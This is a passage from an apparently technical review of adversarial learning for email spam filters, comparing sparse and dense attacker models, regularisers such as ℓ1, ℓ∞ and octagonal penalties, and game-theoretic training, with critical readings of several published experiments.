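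The budget comes from a theorem by Xu and others on linear regression. Fitting a regression with an ℓ1 penalty of strength λ is equivalent to fitting one without a penalty while an opponent adds the worst possible noise to the data. The noise in each feature, taken over all messages, can have an ℓ2 length of at most λ. Wang reasons that a real spammer can do at least as much damage as this opponent. If the noise in each of d features has length λ*, the total length is √d × λ*. Adding the same α to n messages gives a total length of √n times the ℓ2 norm of α. Equating the two totals gives α a norm of √d × λ*/√n.

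The last step converts this ℓ2 length to an ℓ1 size by assuming that all entries of α are equal, which makes the change as dense as possible. If α has only one nonzero entry, its ℓ1 and ℓ2 sizes are the same and the factor of √d disappears. With 50 features, the budget for such an attack with the same ℓ2 length would be about a seventh of the one Wang uses. The theorem is also about squared-error regression, while most of the experiments use logistic loss, and its noise can alter ham as well as spam, so the budget is best treated as a rule of thumb.

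The budget works reasonably well as a stopping point. On a set of mailing-list messages, Wang let the game run past the budget and tested the filter from each round on six later years of mail. Filters were scored by F-measure, which combines the share of blocked messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks; 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.955 with no attack to 0.960 at 1.1 times the budget, then fell to 0.958 at 1.5 times. The filter from the best round scored slightly lower than the original in the first test year (0.970 against 0.973) but higher in the last (0.938 against 0.931).

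### The seven that became a nine

Wang illustrates the difference between the two attacks with 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. Sevens stand for spam and nines for ham. The classifier has an ℓ2 regulariser, and the adversary wants it to classify a seven as a nine.

The dense attack changes many pixels slightly and leaves a smudged seven, while the sparse attack changes only one pixel. A university news item, UTS (2015), describes that pixel as an extra dot in the centre-left of the image and reports that it fooled a well-trained standard SVM. The dot lies roughly where the loop of a nine would pass. According to Wang, it is the most important feature for telling the two digits apart. The formula predicts this choice, because the ℓ1 attacker targets the feature with the largest weight.

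A person still sees a seven with a speck on it. The example supports the case for sparse attacks well, but it doesn't show how often they succeed. Pixels also suit the argument better than words do, because the sender of an image can darken any pixel by any amount.

### Six years of later mail

The main experiment uses 128,117 emails from April 1999 to May 2006. The ham comes from public mailing lists and the spam from a spam trap, an address that exists only to collect it. Wang trained filters on early mail and tested them on the rest. The filters in the table below use logistic loss, and the last two columns give the F-measure.

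| Filter's regulariser | Attack assumed in training | January 2000 to April 2003 | April 2003 to May 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | none | 0.968 | 0.936 |
| ℓ2 | dense | 0.962 | 0.939 |
| ℓ2 | sparse | 0.962 | 0.953 |
| ℓ1 | none | 0.961 | 0.922 |
| ℓ1 | dense | 0.964 | 0.951 |
| ℓ1 | sparse | 0.970 | 0.955 |

The ℓ1 filter paired with a sparse attacker did best in both periods. From results like these, *On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* concludes that filters with ℓ1 regularisers are the best defence against sparse attacks, and Yin and colleagues repeat the conclusion in the journal version.

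The table supports modelling the spammer as sparse, but it is weak evidence for choosing the ℓ1 filter over the ℓ2 filter. Without a game, the ℓ1 filter did worse than the ℓ2 filter in both periods, by 0.014 in the later one. When both trained against a sparse attacker, the ℓ1 filter did better by 0.008 in the earlier period but by only 0.002 in the later one. Most of the improvement on later mail came from training against the attacker. Assuming a sparse attacker instead of a dense one improved the ℓ2 filter by 0.014 on later mail and the ℓ1 filter by 0.004.

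The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In the run that tested the budget, the ℓ1 filter with no attack averaged 0.939 over the last three years, but the table gives 0.922 for nearly the same period. The best round of that run averaged 0.948, so the game raised the average by 0.009 in that run, compared with 0.033 in the table. Different training samples might explain the gap, but Wang doesn't discuss it.

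With other loss functions, the sparse game's advantage over an ordinary ℓ1 filter on later mail was 0.015 (square loss) and 0.009 (hinge loss), with almost no difference on earlier mail. Wang also compared the sparse game with two other methods. One, a zero-sum game by Liu and colleagues, scored 0.926 on later mail with square loss, against 0.937 for the sparse game, and 0.927 against 0.941 with hinge loss. On earlier mail it scored lower than even the ordinary filter, by 0.018 with square loss and 0.035 with hinge loss.

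The other rival was a robust SVM by Zhou and others, which scored 0.936 on later mail with hinge loss. Wang used the version that assumes a "free-range" attack, in which the adversary can move a message anywhere within the valid range of each feature, though Wang limited the attack to the same budget. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, who helped design the SVM, write in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* that this assumption is often too pessimistic, because a filter that expects severe attacks loses accuracy when the real ones are mild. They report much better results from a "restrained" version, in which the adversary can't change a message so much that it loses its malicious use. The restrained version would have been a fairer comparison, since it uses the same idea as the sparse game.

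### Thirteen features that aren't words

Wang also counted the features that the sparse attacker changed. Over about 200 rounds against an ℓ2 filter, the number levelled off at 13 out of 50. This fits the formula, because each attack changes one feature and retraining then makes a different feature the most attractive one to change. The dense attacker was likely to change all 50 in every round.

However, each of these 50 features is a weighted sum of word and symbol features, not a single word. Wang used principal component analysis to compress the original 266,378 features into these sums. (The thesis uses a kernel version of the method, but its kernel makes it equivalent to the ordinary version.) A spammer has to change more than one word to change one sum without changing the others.

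Changing one feature without affecting the others can require changing several words. Suppose the filter's first feature is 0.6 × "money" + 0.8 × "offer" and its second is 0.8 × "money" − 0.6 × "offer", where each word stands for its count in the email. To raise the first feature by 1 and leave the second unchanged, the spammer has to raise the count of "money" by 0.6 and the count of "offer" by 0.8, but an email can't contain a fraction of a word. With 50 such features, changing only one can require exact adjustments to as many as 50 words.

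An attack that is sparse in Wang's features may therefore be dense in the text. The argument for sparse attacks was that the reader should still recognise the offer, which depends only on changes to the text. The features in the digit experiment are the pixels a person sees, so the number of changed features is a suitable measure there, but it isn't in the main email experiment.

Wang also argues for the sparse attacker on the grounds that the game with sparse changes settles in fewer rounds and with a smaller total change. But the comparison measures both attackers' changes by their ℓ1 size. An attacker who minimises ℓ1 size should do better on that measure, much as the ℓ2 attacker would if the changes were measured by Euclidean length.

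### The evidence for ℓ1 regularisers

Besides the mail results, Wang offers a theoretical argument and an experiment in which the filter cannot retrain. In the theoretical argument, an attack changes the score by w₁α₁ + w₂α₂ and so on. Wang reasons that if both w and α have mostly zero entries, this sum will probably be zero and the attack will do nothing.

That would be true if the spammer chose features at random, but the spammer in Wang's own game can see the weights and picks the features with the largest ones, so the sum is never zero when there is an attack.

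The experiment has the same weakness. It uses Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features, most of them the frequencies of particular words. The simulated attacker picks a fifth of the features at random, then lowers those with positive weights by up to 40%, raises those with negative weights by the same percentage, and leaves those with zero weight unchanged. As the percentage grew, the ℓ1 filter's performance fell much more slowly than the ℓ2 filter's.

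An ℓ1 filter ignores many features, so a random attack wastes some of its changes on them, whereas a spammer who knew the weights would change only the features the filter uses. The attacker in this experiment also changes word frequencies by a percentage, and a frequency of zero raised by 40% is still zero. It can therefore make a good word already in the message more frequent but can't add a new one, which rules out the oldest and most common attack on spam filters. The experiment shows that ℓ1 filters tolerate random, proportional changes, but it provides little evidence about sparse attacks by someone who chooses which features to change.

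In a third test of the effect of the assumed attack, Wang trained ℓ2 filters on the first 400 emails against either a dense or a sparse attacker, then tested them on the last 4,000. When the filters blocked the same share of legitimate email, those trained against the sparse attacker let less spam through. But the plotted comparison begins at a false positive rate of about 40%. No one would use a filter that blocks that much legitimate email, and the ranking may not hold at a rate of 0.1%.

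The robust regression theorem is a more serious argument for ℓ1, but it assumes an attacker who can change every feature at once, which fits a dense attack better than a sparse one. Demontis and colleagues recommend the opposite for sparse attacks, namely more even weights.

### Who moves first

The adversary moves first in Liu and Chawla's game, as does the spammer in the simulation by Kantarcioglu and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues classify the whole field by which player moves first. In a Stackelberg game, the second player knows more, but the first can influence which responses are worthwhile.

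The order of moves can determine how much spam gets through. Suppose spam has two signs, an odd link and an odd subject line. The spammer can hide only one, and the filter can check only one. If the spammer goes first and hides the link, the filter checks the subject line and blocks all the spam. If the filter goes first and checks the link, the spammer hides it and all the spam gets through. If neither can see the other's choice, both do best to choose at random, and half the spam gets through.

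Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue that the filter should move first. A game in which the spammer moves first assumes that the spammer reveals how future spam will differ before the filter's owner chooses the weights. In their view, this contradicts the idea of an adversarial problem and leaves the owner only an easy optimisation problem. Real filters are already in use when the next campaign arrives, and a spammer can test messages against them.

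A filter trained as the follower, moving after the spammer, is the best reply to the last shift in the simulation, but it offers no protection against a spammer who studies the new weights and shifts again. This order still has some merit, because a filter's owner can retrain after seeing new spam. In practice, the spammer and the owner take turns.

Brückner and Scheffer had earlier studied the game in which both sides commit at the same time. According to them, playing the equilibrium of that game guarantees the filter a good result only if the spammer is rational and also plays the equilibrium, there is only one equilibrium, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter before writing the spam. A spammer with a test account on the same mail service can violate the last condition.

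### Planning for the reply

When the filter moves first, its owner must anticipate the sender's best reply to every possible choice of weights. Brückner and Scheffer express this as a bilevel problem in which the outer objective is the filter's loss on the altered mail and the inner objective is the sender's costs. If several replies are equally good for the sender, the filter's owner prepares for the one that causes the highest loss.

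Such problems are hard in general. Even when every objective and constraint is linear, they are NP-hard. Brückner and Scheffer make theirs manageable by charging the sender half the average squared ℓ2 distance between the original and altered features, and by requiring the sender's loss to be convex and smooth. The sender then has exactly one best reply in terms of features, and the altered version of message i has a simple form:

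altered features = original features + τᵢ × w

The sender's reply moves each message along the weight vector by an amount τᵢ, which is negative when the sender wants a lower score. An equation linking τᵢ to the weights replaces the inner optimisation, leaving a single problem with one such equation per message. That problem is generally not convex, but standard methods can find a locally good solution if both players' losses are smooth enough.

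This model gives every message its own τᵢ, which is more realistic than Liu and Chawla's single shift because a sender can leave alone a message that already passes. But all the changes are dense, as they always are with a squared ℓ2 penalty. The theorem also requires that every combination of feature values be possible, which isn't true of yes/no word features. An ℓ1 penalty would break the derivation at a different point, because it isn't smooth at zero and can leave the spammer with several equally good replies.

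Wang also objects that Brückner and Scheffer's model lets the adversary change ham as well as spam, although people who send legitimate mail hardly change their behaviour. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders as one player, but they allow for different costs and note that a model could forbid changes to ham. Zhou and colleagues report in their survey of the field that the version with logistic loss resisted attacks better than the baseline methods.

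Li and Vorobeychik's SMA, described earlier, also has the filter move first, but it doesn't need smooth equations, so it can handle features that record only whether a word is present.

### Play that never settles

Taking turns is much easier than solving a bilevel problem, and engineers use it widely under the name adversarial training. They attack the current model, retrain it on the attacked data, and repeat. This process may not settle on a useful result. In the example with the link and the subject line, it never ends, because each player keeps switching in response to the other.

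Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that an ordinary linear classifier does not necessarily behave better. In their zero-sum game, the classifier is a linear SVM, and the attacker can move every feature of every example by up to a fixed amount. Each feature's averages in the two classes are equal in size and opposite in sign, and the features are independent of each other within a class. They call a feature non-robust if the attacker's limit is at least as large as the size of its average.

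Suppose a feature averages 0.5 in spam and −0.5 in ham, and the attacker can move it by 1. An ordinary filter gives it a positive weight. The attacker lowers it to −0.5 in spam and raises it to 0.5 in ham. Spam now has the lower average, so the retrained filter gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then starts again from the original mail, raising the feature to 1.5 in spam and lowering it to −1.5 in ham. The next filter makes the weight positive again.

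Balcan and colleagues show that the weight of a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next, though it may become zero. They then describe data on which it doesn't become zero. In this data, one feature predicts the label fairly reliably and is robust to the attack, while many weak features are non-robust but very accurate together. If there are enough weak features and the regularisation is strong enough, the filter keeps using them and the weights never converge.

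A spam filter with many weak word clues is fairly similar to this, but an important difference is that spammers can't alter other people's ham. In the example, a limit of 1 would only let the spammer make the average for spam equal to the average for ham. With a limit of 1.5, the average for spam would move past the average for ham to −1, and the reversals could start again.

The game does have an equilibrium. In the one that Balcan and colleagues construct, the attacker moves each non-robust feature just far enough to give it an average of zero in both classes, and the filter gives it no weight. Giving weight to these features would not improve the filter, because they carry no information, and the attacker can't gain by moving them differently while the filter ignores them. Every equilibrium of the game has the same filter, with zero weight on all the non-robust features.

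In a synthetic test with 10,000 training examples, the filter's weights kept fluctuating when attacker and filter took turns. The resulting classifier was perfect on unaltered data, but every example was close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push it across. Balcan and colleagues got a stable, robust classifier by writing the formula for the worst attack into the training objective and solving it once. Like the leader in Brückner and Scheffer's spam game, the filter's owner then plans for the next attack instead of reacting to the last one.

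Wang's game also fails if it runs too long, because each new shift adds to the earlier ones and the spam drifts towards the ham until the filter can't separate them. Only stopping at the budget prevents this. Liu and Chawla set no such budget and stop when the payoff no longer rises, but that can also happen partway through a cycle. Li and Vorobeychik's RAD also alternates between attack and retraining, but it keeps every earlier attack in the training data. In the example with a limit of 1.5, the data would soon include spam at 0.5, −1 and 2, on both sides of the ham at −0.5. A filter trained on all of it can't simply reverse the weight each time, because it would then misclassify the spam from the previous round.

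## Sparse or even weights: which classifier resists better

*On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* and the journal version by Yin and colleagues recommend ℓ1 regularisers, which give most features a weight of zero, as the best defence against a spammer who changes only a few features. They recommend this even though a filter that relies on few features looks like an easy target for such a spammer. Demontis and colleagues recommend ℓ∞ regularisers, which keep almost every feature in use and make the weights nearly equal. Both recommendations concern linear filters and a spammer who limits the ℓ1 norm of the change, so they can't both hold as general rules.

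The advice to spread weight across features predates the dispute. Globerson and Roweis (2006) warned against giving any single feature too much weight, since features can change their distribution over time or disappear when a sensor fails. They considered regularisers that only even out the weights too generic, and derived a classifier from a game instead. Kolcz and Teo (2009) made the case for more even weights at a conference on email and spam, in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*. Lowd and Meek's results also support the advice, since shrinking the weights of their logistic regression filter made it harder to evade.

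In the doctoral thesis *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, which covers the spam experiments in detail, Demontis (2018) objects that earlier proposals for even weights rested on heuristics. Nobody had shown under which attacks even weights were the best choice. The argument that they are best against sparse attacks depends on the dual norm.

### Dual norms

In the earlier example with weights (4, 3), a budget of 1 let the ℓ1 attacker lower the score by 4, the ℓ2 attacker by 5 and the ℓ∞ attacker by 7. Each of these numbers is a norm of the weights. The largest weight is 4, the Euclidean length of the weights is 5, and their sum is 7.

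The dual norm of a list of weights w is the largest value that w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … can reach when the change δ has size at most 1. It therefore measures how far the attacker can move the classifier's score with one unit of budget, and it depends on how the attacker measures size.

| Norm that limits the attacker | Dual norm of the weights | Value for (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞, the largest absolute weight | 4 |
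| ℓ2 | ℓ2, the Euclidean length | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1, the sum of absolute weights | 7 |

The first row follows from replacing every weight by the largest one:

Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ max |wᵢ| × Σ |δᵢ|

Demontis shows that a sparse attack can lower the classifier's score by at most the largest absolute weight times the ℓ1 size of the change. The score falls by exactly this much when the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight, in the direction that lowers the score. With yes/no features, each changed word adds 1 to the ℓ1 size, so a spammer who changes k words lowers the score by at most k times the largest absolute weight.

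Shrinking the largest weight helps only if the score doesn't shrink with it. Halving every weight and the constant also halves the score, so the spammer needs the same changes. The hinge loss of an SVM prevents this by penalizing spam messages that score below 1. A message that scores exactly 1 needs a change of at least 1 / max |wᵢ| in the ℓ1 norm to get through, so minimizing the largest weight maximizes this distance.

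### From the worst attack to a regulariser

*Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves a related result about training. It treats future messages as disturbed copies of the training messages. An imaginary opponent may shift the features of any training message, spam or ham, provided the sizes of all the shifts total at most c. The filter's owner looks for the weights with the smallest hinge loss under the most damaging shifts.

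A spam message that scores 0.5 has a loss of 0.5. If the classifier's weights are (4, 3) and the opponent has an ℓ1 budget of 0.5, the opponent lowers the first feature by 0.5, which lowers the score by 2, to −1.5. The loss rises by the same amount, to 2.5.

A spam message that scores 2 has zero loss. The same shift lowers its score to 0 but raises its loss by only 1, because the loss stays at zero until the score falls below 1. So a shift of a given size can raise the loss of any spam message by at most that size times the dual norm of the weights. The same bound holds for ham, with the direction of the shift reversed.

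Adding this up over all the messages, the total loss can rise by at most c times the dual norm, however the opponent divides the budget. The opponent can reach this maximum by spending everything on one message that the filter already misclassifies. Xu and colleagues assume that the training data are not separable, meaning that no linear filter gets every training message right, so such a message always exists. The result is

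worst-case loss = ordinary loss + c × (dual norm of the weights)

The right-hand side is what a regularised SVM minimises. Training against the opponent and training with a regulariser are the same problem. If the ℓ1 norm limits the opponent, the regulariser is the ℓ∞ norm, and the owner minimises

Σ hinge loss + c × max |wᵢ|

Demontis and colleagues call a classifier of this kind an infinity-norm SVM. Standard linear programming methods can train it.

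The same theorem also matches an ℓ1 regulariser with an ℓ∞ attacker, who makes a dense attack by changing every feature by the same amount. The regression theorem behind Wang's case for ℓ1 regularisers has the same limitation, so neither theorem supports using an ℓ1 regulariser against an attacker who changes only a few features.

### How well the opponent resembles a spammer

The opponent in the proof doesn't behave like a real spammer. It can use its whole budget on a message that the filter already misclassifies, but a spammer would gain nothing from making a delivered message look even more like ham. It also has a single budget for all the messages, whereas a spammer can alter every message in a campaign.

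Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because they consider separate budgets far too pessimistic for ordinary noise. If each of m training messages had its own budget of c, the total could reach mc, and the matching penalty could be m times as strong. Separate budgets may be more realistic for spam. With a budget of c for each spam message, the filter has to give the message a score of at least 1 plus c times the dual norm to avoid any loss. The formula is no longer a simple penalty added to the loss, but it contains the same norm, so the damage an ℓ1 attacker can do still depends on the largest weight.

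The theorem also assumes that the training data are non-separable, which may often be untrue. With 200 word features and 500 training messages, some linear filter might well classify every message correctly. The penalised loss is then an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but may not equal it.

The assumed opponent also has power over ham, which real spammers don't have. The classifier's owner can allow for this by penalising errors on spam and ham differently. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016), which tested linear and nonlinear classifiers on spam and malicious PDF files, reports that both the choice of regulariser and unequal penalties made linear classifiers more secure. Demontis later described the improvement from unequal penalties as slight.

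These objections weaken the exact equivalence more than they weaken the recommendation. The limit on how far the score can drop does not assume an opponent in the training data, and it holds for each message separately, whether or not the data are separable.

### The test on spam

Demontis and colleagues tested the recommendation on the TREC 2007 collection, which contains about 25,000 ham and 50,000 spam emails. They built a dictionary from the first 5,000 emails, using SpamAssassin's method of splitting text, and kept the 200 words most informative about the class. They then drew 500 ham and 500 spam messages at random and used half for training and half for testing. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

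Each filter was an SVM with the hinge loss and a different regulariser: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, the elastic net (a mix of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties) or the paper's own octagonal regulariser (a mix of ℓ1 and ℓ∞). The attacker could add and remove words, with each addition counting the same as each removal, and altered every spam message in the test set.

They described the weights of each filter with two measures. Sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero. Evenness is

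Σ |wᵢ| / (d × max |wᵢ|)

where d is the number of features. This is the average absolute weight divided by the largest. It equals 1 when all the weights have the same absolute value and 1/d when only one of them is not zero. Dividing 1 by the evenness tells how much more a spammer gains from changing the most heavily weighted word than from changing a word chosen at random. The last column of the table gives this ratio.

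| Regulariser | Sparsity | Evenness | Largest weight ÷ average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (standard SVM) | 0% | 37% | 2.7 |
| ℓ∞ | 4% | 96% | 1.04 |
| ℓ1 | 86% | 4% | 25 |
| Elastic net | 67% | 6% | 17 |
| Octagonal | 12% | 88% | 1.1 |

The ℓ1 filter used about 28 of the 200 words, and its largest weight was 25 times the average. In the ℓ∞ filter, 96% of the weights were nonzero and the average was 96% of the largest, so the nonzero weights must have been almost identical in size. Such a filter roughly counts the spam words in a message, subtracts the number of ham words and compares the difference with a constant.

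Demontis and colleagues measured performance using the ROC curve, which plots the share of spam caught against the share of ham blocked as the filter's threshold moves. They took the area under the part of the curve where the filter blocks at most 10% of ham, and recalculated it as the attacker changed more words, up to 40 per message. The ℓ∞ filter's performance fell most gradually. They present the comparison as curves and don't state how much each filter lost at a given number of changes.

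The way they tuned the filters complicates the result. They set the strength of each regulariser by five-fold cross-validation, but instead of maximising accuracy alone, they maximised

AUC + 0.2 × evenness + 0.1 × sparsity

where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1 and a filter that guesses has 0.5. Raising the evenness from 4% to 96% adds 0.18 to this total, more than a third of the difference between guessing and perfection. The tuning could thus accept a considerable loss of accuracy for the sake of even weights. It could also have made the ℓ1 filter sparser, and perhaps more fragile, than accuracy alone would have made it. A comparison with each filter tuned for its performance under attack would have been more convincing.

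Demontis also reports attacks on a single image of a handwritten 9, meant to make the classifier read it as an 8. One of the attacks is dense, which makes little sense for spam but tests the other half of the theory. A score below zero means the attack succeeded.

| Regulariser | Score after sparse attack | Score after dense attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | −0.19 | 0.24 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.1 | −0.84 |
| ℓ1 | −4.2 | −0.083 |
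| Elastic net | −0.68 | 1.8 |
| Octagonal | 0.032 | −0.11 |

The ℓ∞ classifier withstood the sparse attack but failed against the dense one. The standard SVM withstood the dense attack but failed against the sparse one. Both results are as expected from the dual norms for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attackers. The ℓ1 classifier failed against both attacks. These results are weak evidence because they come from one digit, and only the signs of the scores can be compared across classifiers because each classifier has its own scale.

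### The octagonal compromise

Even weights have a practical disadvantage. A filter that uses every feature takes more memory and time than one that uses a few, and its decisions are harder to explain. This matters on phones and embedded devices. Demontis and colleagues therefore combined the two regularisers:

(1 − ρ) × Σ |wᵢ| + ρ × max |wᵢ|

Raising ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes the weights less sparse and the classifier more secure. With two features, the weights that have the same penalty form an octagon, which explains the name.

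An ℓ∞ penalty depends only on the largest weight, so setting a smaller weight to zero doesn't reduce it. The ℓ1 part increases with the size of every weight. In the earlier example of two words that need a combined weight of 4, setting ρ = 0.5 gives a penalty of 4 if one word carries all the weight and 3 if they share it equally, so training still favors an even split. But a third word that hardly improves accuracy now adds to the penalty, so training sets its weight to zero.

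On the spam data, the octagonal filter, a compromise between sparse and even weights, gave zero weight to only about 24 of 200 words, compared with 8 for the ℓ∞ filter. It did better on malicious PDF files, where it gave zero weight to 69% of the 114 features and still resisted the attack reasonably well.

The PDF results also show a weakness in the evenness measure. The octagonal filter was more secure than the standard SVM, even though its evenness was only 29%, against 47% for the SVM. Demontis explains that the attacker could only raise feature values, whereas the measure counts all the weights. When a spammer can only add words, the weights of the ham words need to be even, but evenness among the spam words doesn't help because the spammer can't remove them.

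### A recent case for sparsity

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, seem to support sparse weights instead. They compressed images into 100 to 200 numbers before passing them to a small neural network. Ordinary principal component analysis computes each number from all the pixels, while a sparse version uses only a few, about 5% in the experiments with handwritten digits. When an attacker shifted every pixel by up to 0.1 in the harmful direction, accuracy on the digits fell below 80% with the ordinary version but stayed above 95% with the sparse one. At 0.2, accuracy was about 70% with the sparse version and little better than guessing with the ordinary one.

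However, the paper's attacks and theory cover only ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, not ℓ1 or ℓ0, and it doesn't consider text. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, Steunou and colleagues prove that the prediction can't change if the margin exceeds the attack size times the ℓ1 norm of the pixel weights. This is the last row of the table of dual norms.

Under their definition, each sparse component has a Euclidean length of 1. If a component spreads its weight equally over all 784 pixels of a digit, each weight is 1/28, or 0.036, and the weights add up to 28. If it spreads its weight equally over only 39 pixels, each weight is 0.16 and the sum is 6.2. Shifting every pixel by the same amount then has less than a quarter of its former effect on the component, but changing one of those 39 pixels has more than four times the effect.

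The Euclidean length is 1 in both cases, so this calculation predicts no difference under an ℓ2 attack. But Steunou and colleagues found that the sparse version resisted ℓ2 attacks better, so something besides the size of the weights may have helped. Their results are still consistent with the theory Demontis and colleagues use, and they aren't evidence that sparse weights protect against sparse attacks.

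### Why the two sides reach different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how much the spammer knows. In the experiment by Demontis and colleagues, the attacker targets the words with the largest weights. In Wang's experiment with a fixed filter, the attacker picks features at random. If an attacker changes one randomly chosen feature by one unit in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls on average by the sum of the absolute weights divided by the number of features. An ℓ1 regulariser keeps this sum small, so it is a sensible defence against a spammer who guesses, while an ℓ∞ regulariser is a defence against one who has found the words with the largest weights.

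Real spammers fall between these extremes. Lowd and Meek's logistic regression filter, which had a few extreme weights, became much easier to evade once the spammer could send test messages. The better regulariser may therefore depend on whether spammers can open a test account on the mail service.

The two sides also differ over whether the filter can retrain after an attack. Demontis and colleagues train a filter once and then attack it, while Wang's filter retrains after every shift. A sparse filter that retrains can recover by dropping a feature the spammer has spoiled and putting weight on another. An experiment with a fixed filter can't detect this advantage. But retraining comes too late to stop spam delivered before the next update, which could be a million messages.

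Wang's spammer makes retraining easier by adding the same shift to every message. If all spam contains more of one ham word, the change is obvious in the new training data. Demontis and colleagues alter each message separately. With yes/no features, the changes can differ between messages, since a spammer can't remove "pills" from a message that never contained it. A filter's owner would probably find varied changes harder to learn from.

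The two sets of experiments measure different kinds of resistance. Wang's main test used later mail that nobody had altered for the experiment, so its results also reflect how spam and ham changed over the years. Demontis and colleagues drew their training and test messages at random from one collection, so they measured the effect of deliberate changes without this drift. A sparse filter could therefore do well in the first test and badly in the second without the results contradicting each other.

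The regulariser may also matter less when training includes the attack. Li and Vorobeychik's SMA has an ℓ1 regulariser and still did better than an SVM with an ℓ∞ regulariser. A penalty on the largest weight prepares the classifier for any attack within a given ℓ1 size, but a program that computes the attacks can also allow for synonyms and for words the spammer would never give up.

### Three filters with the same total weight

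The invented six-word filter can show how much depends on those words. Its absolute weights add up to 8.1. Two other filters divide the same total differently: one gives every word an absolute weight of 1.35, and the other uses only "pills" (+5.3) and "thesis" (−2.8). All three have a constant of −0.5 and score a message containing "pills", "free", "offer" and "click". The weights were chosen by hand for illustration and don't come from an experiment.

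| | Original weights | Even weights | Two words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the spam message | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Evenness | 68% | 100% | 25% |
| Changes needed | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Changes needed if "pills" must stay | 4 | 4 | evasion impossible |

If the spammer may change any word, the filter with even weights is the hardest to evade, while removing "pills" is enough to evade the two-word filter. If the spammer has to keep "pills", the order reverses, because adding "thesis" lowers the two-word filter's score only to 2.0 and no other word affects it.

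A spammer who picks one of the six words at random and changes it in the helpful direction lowers the score by 1.35 on average with any of the three filters, because their total weight is the same. The sparse filter is easier to evade only if the spammer knows the weights.

The two-word filter's apparent strength also depends on the spammer having no other word for the product. Replacing "pills" with "tablets" is enough to get the message through, whereas the filter with even weights still requires four changes. The heavy weight on "pills" can also make the filter block legitimate email. An email from a pharmacist that contains "pills" and "meeting" scores 4.8 on the two-word filter, 0.3 on the original and −0.5 on the one with even weights, so only the last lets it through.

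### Weights in proportion to the cost of a change

Even weights resist an ℓ1 attacker best only if every change costs the same. If changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ, as in Lowd and Meek's weighted cost, an attacker can lower the classifier's score by at most max |wᵢ|/aᵢ per unit of budget, which is the dual norm for the weighted cost. Keeping this maximum small requires limiting each weight in proportion to the cost of changing its feature.

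Suppose, as before, that removing "pills" costs the spammer 5 and any other change costs 1. Dividing the total weight of 8.1 in proportion to these costs gives "pills" a weight of 4.05 and each of the other words 0.81. The spam message scores 5.98, and the lowest-cost successful attack removes "pills" and makes three other changes, at a cost of 8. With the same costs, evading the original filter costs 4, the filter with even weights 4 and the two-word filter 5. The drawback is that the new filter marks the pharmacist's email containing "pills" and "meeting" as spam, with a score of 2.74.

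Demontis proposes a practical version of this idea, a secure SVM in which the designer sets separate lower and upper limits for each weight. It is otherwise a standard SVM with an ℓ2 regulariser, so it can handle large data sets. In tests on Android malware, it resisted attacks better than other classifiers, including earlier secure ones, without losing significant accuracy when there was no attack.

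Designers have a stronger basis for setting the limits in malware detection, because removing certain features can stop a program from working. In email, the effect of removing a word depends on the available substitutes. If buyers respond to "tablets" as readily as to "pills", the spammer loses almost nothing by removing "pills", and the weight of "pills" should be as tightly limited as any other.

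## Choosing features and training on attacked messages

A regulariser limits a filter's weights without accounting for how a spammer might change any particular message. Other defences address the attack more directly. A filter's owner can train the filter to work when the most useful words are missing, choose features that are harder to exploit, retrain on simulated attacks, or classify parts of a message separately.

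### Training for missing words

*Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) trains a filter as if an opponent will delete K features from every message, spam or ham, by setting them to zero. The opponent knows the filter's weights and can delete different features from each message.

With y = +1 for spam and −1 for ham, each feature contributes y × weight × value towards the correct classification. The most damaging choice is to delete the K largest contributions. If they add up to s, the worst-case hinge loss for that message is

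max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

The filter's owner minimises the total of these losses plus a squared ℓ2 penalty on the weights.

The invented six-word filter gives the message with "pills", "free", "offer" and "click" a score of 4.8. With K = 2, the opponent deletes "pills" and "free", which contribute 3.5. The score falls to 1.3, so the loss is still zero. With K = 3, the opponent also deletes "offer", the score falls to 0.3 and the loss is 0.7.

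Training is awkward because the K largest contributions change whenever the weights change. Globerson and Roweis address this by rewriting s as the minimum, over all numbers z, of K times z plus the sum of the amounts by which contributions exceed z. In the example with K = 2, z = 1.5 gives 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5, and no other z gives less. Training then becomes a single quadratic program, which standard software can solve. But it needs roughly one variable for every feature of every message. With 1,000 messages and 1,000 features, that is about a million variables, compared with 2,000 for an ordinary SVM.

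They tested the method on Spambase and on 5,000 emails from one author's mailbox, described by 185 terms. They trained each filter on only 50 messages and deleted up to 50 features from the test messages. On Spambase, their filter made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even with nothing deleted. On the personal mail, it did better up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, neither filter beat calling every message ham.

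The method therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy on unattacked messages, but an SVM trained on 50 messages overfits easily, so the comparison is weak evidence about a filter trained on thousands. Globerson and Roweis also chose K using validation messages that had lost as many features as the test messages, whereas a real filter's owner doesn't know in advance how many words a spammer will remove.

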